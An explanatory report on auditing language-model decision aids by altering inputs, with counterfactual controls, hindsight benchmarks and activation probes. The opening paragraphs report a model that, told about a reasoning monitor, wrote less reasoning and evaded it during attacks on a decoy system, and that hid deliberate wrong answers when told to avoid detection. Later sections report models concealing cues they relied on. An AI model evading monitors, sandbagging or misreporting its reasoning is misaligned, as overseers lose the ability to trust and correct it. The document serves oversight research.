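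OpenAI tested whether Astra's reasoning depends on who will read it. Researchers told the model to attack a decoy computer system, and a monitor that could read only the model's reasoning detected every successful attack. When they also told Astra about the monitor, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed substantially more attacks, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. In a few successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

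The same warning made no clear difference in a test where the researchers told Astra to answer questions wrongly. When they also told it to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

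## Auditing a language-model decision aid without trusting its account

A tester who cannot trust a model's explanation can still change what the model reads and see whether its answer changes. The argument for auditing a decision aid in this way has three premises:

1. The tester can name the off-limits information.
2. The tester can make a version of the case without it.
3. Nothing else differs between the two versions.

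If all three hold and the output changes, the model relied on the information, regardless of the explanation it gives. This follows from the definition of reliance, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute a premise. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because a second cue may have led the model to the same answer.

### Naming the information

A tester can remove only the hints they think to look for, and nobody can list every hint about the outcome that several pages of text might contain.

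Software can do part of the search. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a program in which a language model suggests concepts that might affect a decision. The program varies those concepts in the inputs and uses statistical tests to find the ones that change decisions without appearing in the audited model's reasoning. Across seven models and three decision tasks, it found the gender and race biases in hiring that researchers had already identified by hand, as well as new influences such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. A similar program could test for reliance on hindsight cues, but it could not rule out reliance on cues that the language model didn't suggest.

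Testers can also use the audited model to generate cues, provided they treat those cues as guesses. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes asking a model to rewrite an input so that its own decision would change. The tester then submits the rewritten input in a new conversation, because the earlier decision could bias the model.

### Making a version without it

Deleting one sentence may leave other traces of the same event, and a placeholder can become a cue, as one did in HindAudit. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of commercial models' medical reasoning, could not rule out that masking words had itself affected the results, and it recommends a comparison with neutral placeholders.

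Adding a cue to a case that has none is often easier, because the tester then knows exactly how the two versions differ. Linzmayer and Elhadad did this with 8,627 multiple-choice questions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They gave each question an added sentence that supported a wrong answer, either with a false clinical claim or by simply asserting that the answer was right. Other versions used a clinical claim or a simple assertion to support the correct answer.

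A planted cue shows how a model responds to that kind of cue, but the model may respond differently to the cues in real records. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a wrong answer 71 percentage points more often when an authority asserted it than without the cue, but only 4 points more often when the patient asserted it. The tester should therefore copy the form in which off-limits information would actually reach the model, such as a line from a discharge summary.

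Planting a cue doesn't help with a remembered outcome, because the memory is present in both versions.

### Keeping everything else the same

Any edit that changes the information also changes the wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, though the first would have looked like evidence of bias without the second for comparison.

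Adding text to a case can also change a model's response, even when the text contains no new diagnostic information. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added either repeated evidence or irrelevant text to medical cases, and the models' next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

Eliminating randomness in a model's output does not establish why its answer changed when the input did. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares urgency ratings with and without a single added phrase, such as a detail about the patient's housing. The models always choose the most probable next token, so a different rating cannot be due to chance, but it might be a reaction to the presence of an extra phrase rather than its meaning. In another set of medical tests, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24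 effects were larger than the models' random variation, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

A control edit should change the text about as much as the test edit does, without changing the information. If the test edit adds a note, the control could add a neutral note of the same length in the same place. The sizes should match because models change their answers more often when an edit is larger. On one triage question, the share of answers a model changed rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the text.

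A paraphrase control can still detect large effects. When the researchers asked a model whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. But the control can be too strict if a supposedly neutral paraphrase alters the meaning, so a result no larger than the control's does not prove that the information had no effect.

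The direction of the changes also helps distinguish reliance on a note from general sensitivity to wording, which should move answers in various directions. A note naming a diagnosis should move answers towards that diagnosis if the model relies on it. In one test by Yang and colleagues, models read biographies and chose between "professor" and "nurse". Changing the gender to female consistently made "professor" less likely. For one model, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase, so counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible.

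### One case or many

A single pair of runs is weak evidence about an individual case, because the model might have changed its answer by chance. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask the question once with a piece of information and four times without it. They count the information as influential if the model gives the answer it suggests when the information is present and at most once in the four runs without it. If the model gives that answer in at least three of those four runs, it would probably have given it anyway. They exclude cases with exactly two matches.

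This rule still makes mistakes. Suppose a suggestion has no effect on a model that gives the suggested answer half the time. If the model gives that answer with the suggestion present, there is a 5/16 chance (about 31%) that at most one of four further runs will match, in which case the rule wrongly labels the suggestion influential. Rates over many cases, compared with a control, are more reliable than the label on any one case.

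Zhou and colleagues used the rule to check whether eleven leading models reported what they relied on. They told each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. Nine models named the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named it in 71% and 55% of those cases. But they also named it in 65% and 23% of the cases where it made no difference, so a mention is not enough to show reliance.

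Training can make these reports more accurate. The researchers corrected the final lines using the results of the removal test, then trained four open models on the corrected answers. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model names influential information and how often it leaves out information that made no difference. But training only on users' suggestions made reports about other kinds of information worse, so a developer would still have to repeat the removal test for each new kind.

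### A false note in 200 triage cases

In an invented example, a hospital is testing a language model that reads the notes written when a patient arrives and suggests a diagnosis. A tester selects 200 patients, none of whom had a blood clot in the lung. The tester copies each case and adds a line to the copy giving such a clot as the final diagnosis, as if someone had pasted it from a later summary.

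| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Model diagnoses a clot | 40 | 100 |
| Those answers that mention the note | Not applicable | 12 |

If the note never led the model to drop a diagnosis of a clot, it changed 60 answers. At most 12 of the explanations for those 60 answers (20%) mention the note. The number could be zero, because all 12 mentions might come from the 40 cases in which the model would have diagnosed a clot anyway. Someone who read only the explanations might think the note had mattered in 12 cases.

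The tester can check the assumption by comparing each patient's answers with and without the note. If the note turned 5 of the original 40 answers away from the diagnosis, it moved 65 others towards the diagnosis, and at most 12 of those 65 (18%) disclose its influence. The tester also needs to try a neutral note. If adding a line about visiting hours raised the number of clot diagnoses from 40 to 46, about 6 of the 60 extra diagnoses could be due to the presence of extra text rather than what the note says.

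Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment is a real counterpart. The table gives the results for false clinical claims first, then for bare assertions. The last column comes from a subset of 1,153 questions and includes cases where the model rejected the false answer.

| Model | Chose the false answer | Visible response did not mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% / 73% | 10% / 73% |
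| gpt-oss-120b | 43% / 62% | 54% / 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% / 49% | 52% / 87% |

The bare assertions misled the models more often than the clinical claims did, and the models mentioned them less. When a response didn't mention the bare assertion, the model had chosen the false answer in 61% to 88% of cases. For the clinical claims, the figures were 2% to 15%, because models often left out claims they had rejected. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of cue was present cannot tell what its omission from a response means.

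Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for altered decisions, with a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean cases. It found 78% of the altered decisions when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% when it read any model's visible responses. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same data to write the instructions on what to look for.

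### Why the note should be false

When the note is true, a model that copies it gives the same answer as one that diagnoses correctly from the symptoms. Suppose instead that all 200 patients really had a clot, and that the model diagnosed it in 150 cases without the note and 190 with it. Someone who saw only the second result might credit the model with 95% accuracy. Comparing the two runs shows that the note changed at least 40 answers. The comparison can't show whether the model also stopped using the symptoms in the other 150 cases once it had the note, because its answer would be the same either way.

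When a note is false, a model that uses the symptoms well should still give the correct diagnosis, while one that follows the note should switch to the note's answer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, the smallest model answered 47% of the questions correctly without a cue. True cues raised this above 88%, but a false assertion lowered it to 13%. Its high score with true cues was therefore poor evidence of medical skill.

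Testing with a false note may underestimate how often a model would rely on a true one, since the symptoms give the model a reason to reject the false note. The test also does not show that following such a note would be unreasonable, because a doctor who found a confirmed diagnosis in the file would probably use it too. The hospital objects because no such diagnosis would exist when a new patient arrives.

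### What carries over from the older tests

Some of the tests for tabular models work just as well with language models, because they involve only the case file or the score. Others need a substitute, and two are usually impossible.

| Older test | Use with a language model |
|---|---|
| Comparing the score with the task's difficulty | Unchanged |
| Silent trial | Unchanged |
| Cutting off records at the first sign of suspicion | Unchanged, if the notes have reliable times |
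| Giving the model only inputs that should be useless | Unchanged; the tester can supply only a case number |
| Comparing old records with live ones | Works for case files, but not for the model's training text |
| Permuting an input | Swap a passage between cases, or plant a false one |
| Shapley attribution | Apply it to passages or statements instead of columns |
| Code analysis | Covers the program that collects the documents, but not what the model learned |
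| Model info sheet | The user can describe the case files, but only the developer can describe the training text |
| Removing an input and retraining | Usually impossible |
| Shuffling the training labels and repeating the analysis | Usually impossible |

Without retraining, testers lose the best way to estimate inflation. For a cue in a case file, they can instead score the model with and without the cue. But they have no equally good alternative when the model remembers an outcome, because clean reference models are scarce and usually much weaker than the model under test.

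A tester can still investigate whether the model uses what it has memorized, as Gao and colleagues did. Since the tester cannot delete the memory, they change the part of the question that triggers it.

### HindsightBench

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, uses the date as this trigger. The protocol needs only the ability to send questions to a model and read its answers. Its 258 cases are monthly snapshots of the American economy from January 2005 to June 2026, containing only figures published by that month. The model reads a snapshot and writes eight market hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. It does this for four versions of the case:

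- The full version includes the date and other context that helps identify it.
- The date-only version removes the other context but keeps the date.
- The masked version removes both.
- The wrong-date version gives a date 66 months away from the real one. September 2008 and March 2014, for instance, are 66 months apart.

Jia measures how much more often the model predicts falls in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm months:

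gap = share of predicted falls in crisis months − share in calm months

The effect of the date is the gap in the date-only version minus the gap in the masked version. For the wrong-date version, Jia calculates the gap twice from the same answers, grouping them first by false date and then by real date. The gap should be larger with the real dates if the model relies on the data, and larger with the false dates if it relies on the date in the prompt.

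Here are the results for five of the 15 models, in percentage points:

| Model | Effect of adding the date | Gap by false dates minus gap by real dates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 |

The effects for the last two models are not statistically significant. Adding the date had a significant effect on all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but on none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Llama 3.1 70B often recalled market directions correctly when asked directly, so it had off-limits information, but adding the date didn't change its predictions in this task enough to show reliance on that information.

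The date effect is not only hindsight. An analyst in December 2008 knew there was a financial crisis, and a model told the date may properly use that knowledge too. Six of the 11 crisis months run from September 2008 to February 2009, so some of the effect could come from legitimate knowledge of earlier months. The wrong-date version shows that models follow the date even when it contradicts the data, but it doesn't separate what people knew by that date from what they learned later. Jia accepts that the effect may reflect knowledge of the period rather than recall of the outcome. A stricter test could use only months just before a crisis that nobody foresaw.

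Masking the date may understate the date effect, because a model may still recognise the month from the economic figures and use its memory. GPT-5.5 correctly named the year of every masked snapshot from before 2025. Jia therefore treats the masking results as a lower bound.

Comparing the four versions also helps identify what triggers the memory. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date added 14.4 points to the gap and the surrounding context added another 19.4. A tester who compared only the full and masked versions would have found the total of 33.8 points and might have attributed all of it to the date.

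Jia also asked each model directly which way the market had moved in each month, 20 times per month. A model's effective cutoff for this task is the last month for which it still regularly gave a direction. Seven of the models with a measurable cutoff also had an official one. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five of them, the same for one and a month later for the other. On dates after the cutoff, adding the date changed the overall share of predicted falls by at most 7.3 points.

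A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost about $19 to $30. The results can depend on how the company runs the model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the date effect fell from 19.3 points with 8-bit numbers to 5.6 points with more precise 16-bit numbers, and was no longer significant. Web search also has to be off, or the model could look up the outcome instead of remembering it.

### Dating the claims in an explanation

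Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for information from after a forecast's reference date in the model's written explanation. Their method splits the explanation into separate claims and finds the earliest date on which each could have been public knowledge. A claim is leaked if that date is later than the reference date. The method requires checking claims against dated sources, except for those that need no search, such as timeless facts.

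The method then weights the claims by their effect on the forecast. It runs the model with different subsets of the claims and calculates a Shapley value for each claim, just as SHAP does for inputs. Writing φ for a claim's Shapley value, the leaked share is:

leaked share = sum of |φ| over leaked claims / sum of |φ| over all claims

Suppose an election forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A claim about the polls contributes +0.2, a claim about a scandal contributes −0.1, and a claim about the final vote count contributes +0.2. The absolute contributions sum to 0.5. Only the vote count dates from after the reference date, so the leaked share is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

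The researchers tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before every model's training cutoff and 827 that resolved after it. They told the models to use only information from before the reference date, and in some tests also gave them a date-filtered search tool.

| Set-up | Questions | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Before the cutoff | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
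| No search | After the cutoff | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Date-filtered search | Before the cutoff | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Date-filtered search | After the cutoff | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Without search, the models could not have known about events after their cutoffs, so the small shares on the later questions are false positives. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to invented claims that happened to have later dates. The higher shares on the earlier questions suggest the method detects remembered information, although the two sets of questions came from different collections. With search, the shares on the later questions rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%, nearly all of which must have come from pages that got past the date filter.

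The method can find only what the explanation states. A model that has memorized an outcome but gives only ordinary reasons for its forecast would have a leaked share of zero. Claude Sonnet 4's 1.0% could therefore mean that it relied less on later knowledge than Qwen3.5 did, or that it mentioned that knowledge less often. The weights can also be too low, because removing a claim does not remove what the model has memorized. If it has memorized who won, removing the claim about the vote count may barely change the forecast.

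The same paper presents a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, that removes leaked claims and makes the final forecast from the rest. It reduced the leaked share on questions after the cutoff to between 2.7% and 4.2%. The model that writes the final forecast still has the same memory, even when its prompt contains only approved claims, so unchecked memory could still influence the forecast, although the researchers say it cannot.

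A test on stock returns suggests how much such memory can help. Qwen3.5 ranked groups of five stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, which included the start of the pandemic. With only an instruction about the date, it scored 0.704, where 0.5 means no relation to the actual ranking. When it also reviewed and corrected its own answer, the leaked share fell from 26.0% to 10.3% and the score fell to 0.602. This is good evidence that the later knowledge it stated was useful, though the correction could also have removed legitimate reasoning.

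### Reading a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for signs of reliance that don't appear in the model's output by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether a hint will change the answer. Training it usually requires examples from the same kind of experiment as before, with and without the hint.

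In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on cases where a hint had raised the probability of the hinted answer. In cases the probes flagged as influenced by the hint, the written reasoning acknowledged the influence 28.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.1% for Gemma 2 9B. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the probes' accuracy on new examples ranged from 83% to 91% across three tasks, and some flagged cases probably involved no influence to acknowledge.

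In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Their probes identified the hinted option from activations at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. The probes worked even when the model had rejected the hint, so the result shows that the information was present but not that the model relied on it.

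The researchers therefore trained other probes to separate answers that had changed because of the hint from answers that merely agreed with it. These probes did better than GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether the hint would change its answer, though far from perfectly (AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.82). The researchers compared single runs with and without the hint, so they may have counted some changes caused by wording as effects of the hint.

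*Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that a probe can find information in a model's activations even when that information does not affect the model's behaviour, and recommends also changing the activations to see whether the output changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers push the activations in the direction a probe has identified and compare the result with a push in a random direction. If both pushes change the answer equally often, the disturbance itself could be the cause.

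Probes may also miss kinds of reliance they were not trained to detect. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested probes on explanations that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Probes trained on explanations that models had written after being told to answer first did not detect the unfaithful explanations in this test. Probes trained on answers changed by hints did, but only for some models and data sources. A probe trained to detect reliance on a professor's suggestion might therefore miss reliance on a discharge summary or a remembered outcome.

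GPT-4o mini, which judged the same explanations without access to activations, was worse at detecting unfaithful ones when the answer was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.68 for wrong answers, compared with 0.83 for correct ones. This matters because about 69% of the unfaithful explanations accompanied wrong answers.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) goes beyond a yes-or-no probe by training a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations. In one experiment, the first model had to find specific primes, such as the 9,950th, which it could not do without help. The researchers then gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". Asking the model whether it had used a shortcut did not reveal the hint, but asking the decoder did. The decoder needs access to the activations, which a hospital using a commercial model through the company's servers normally doesn't have.
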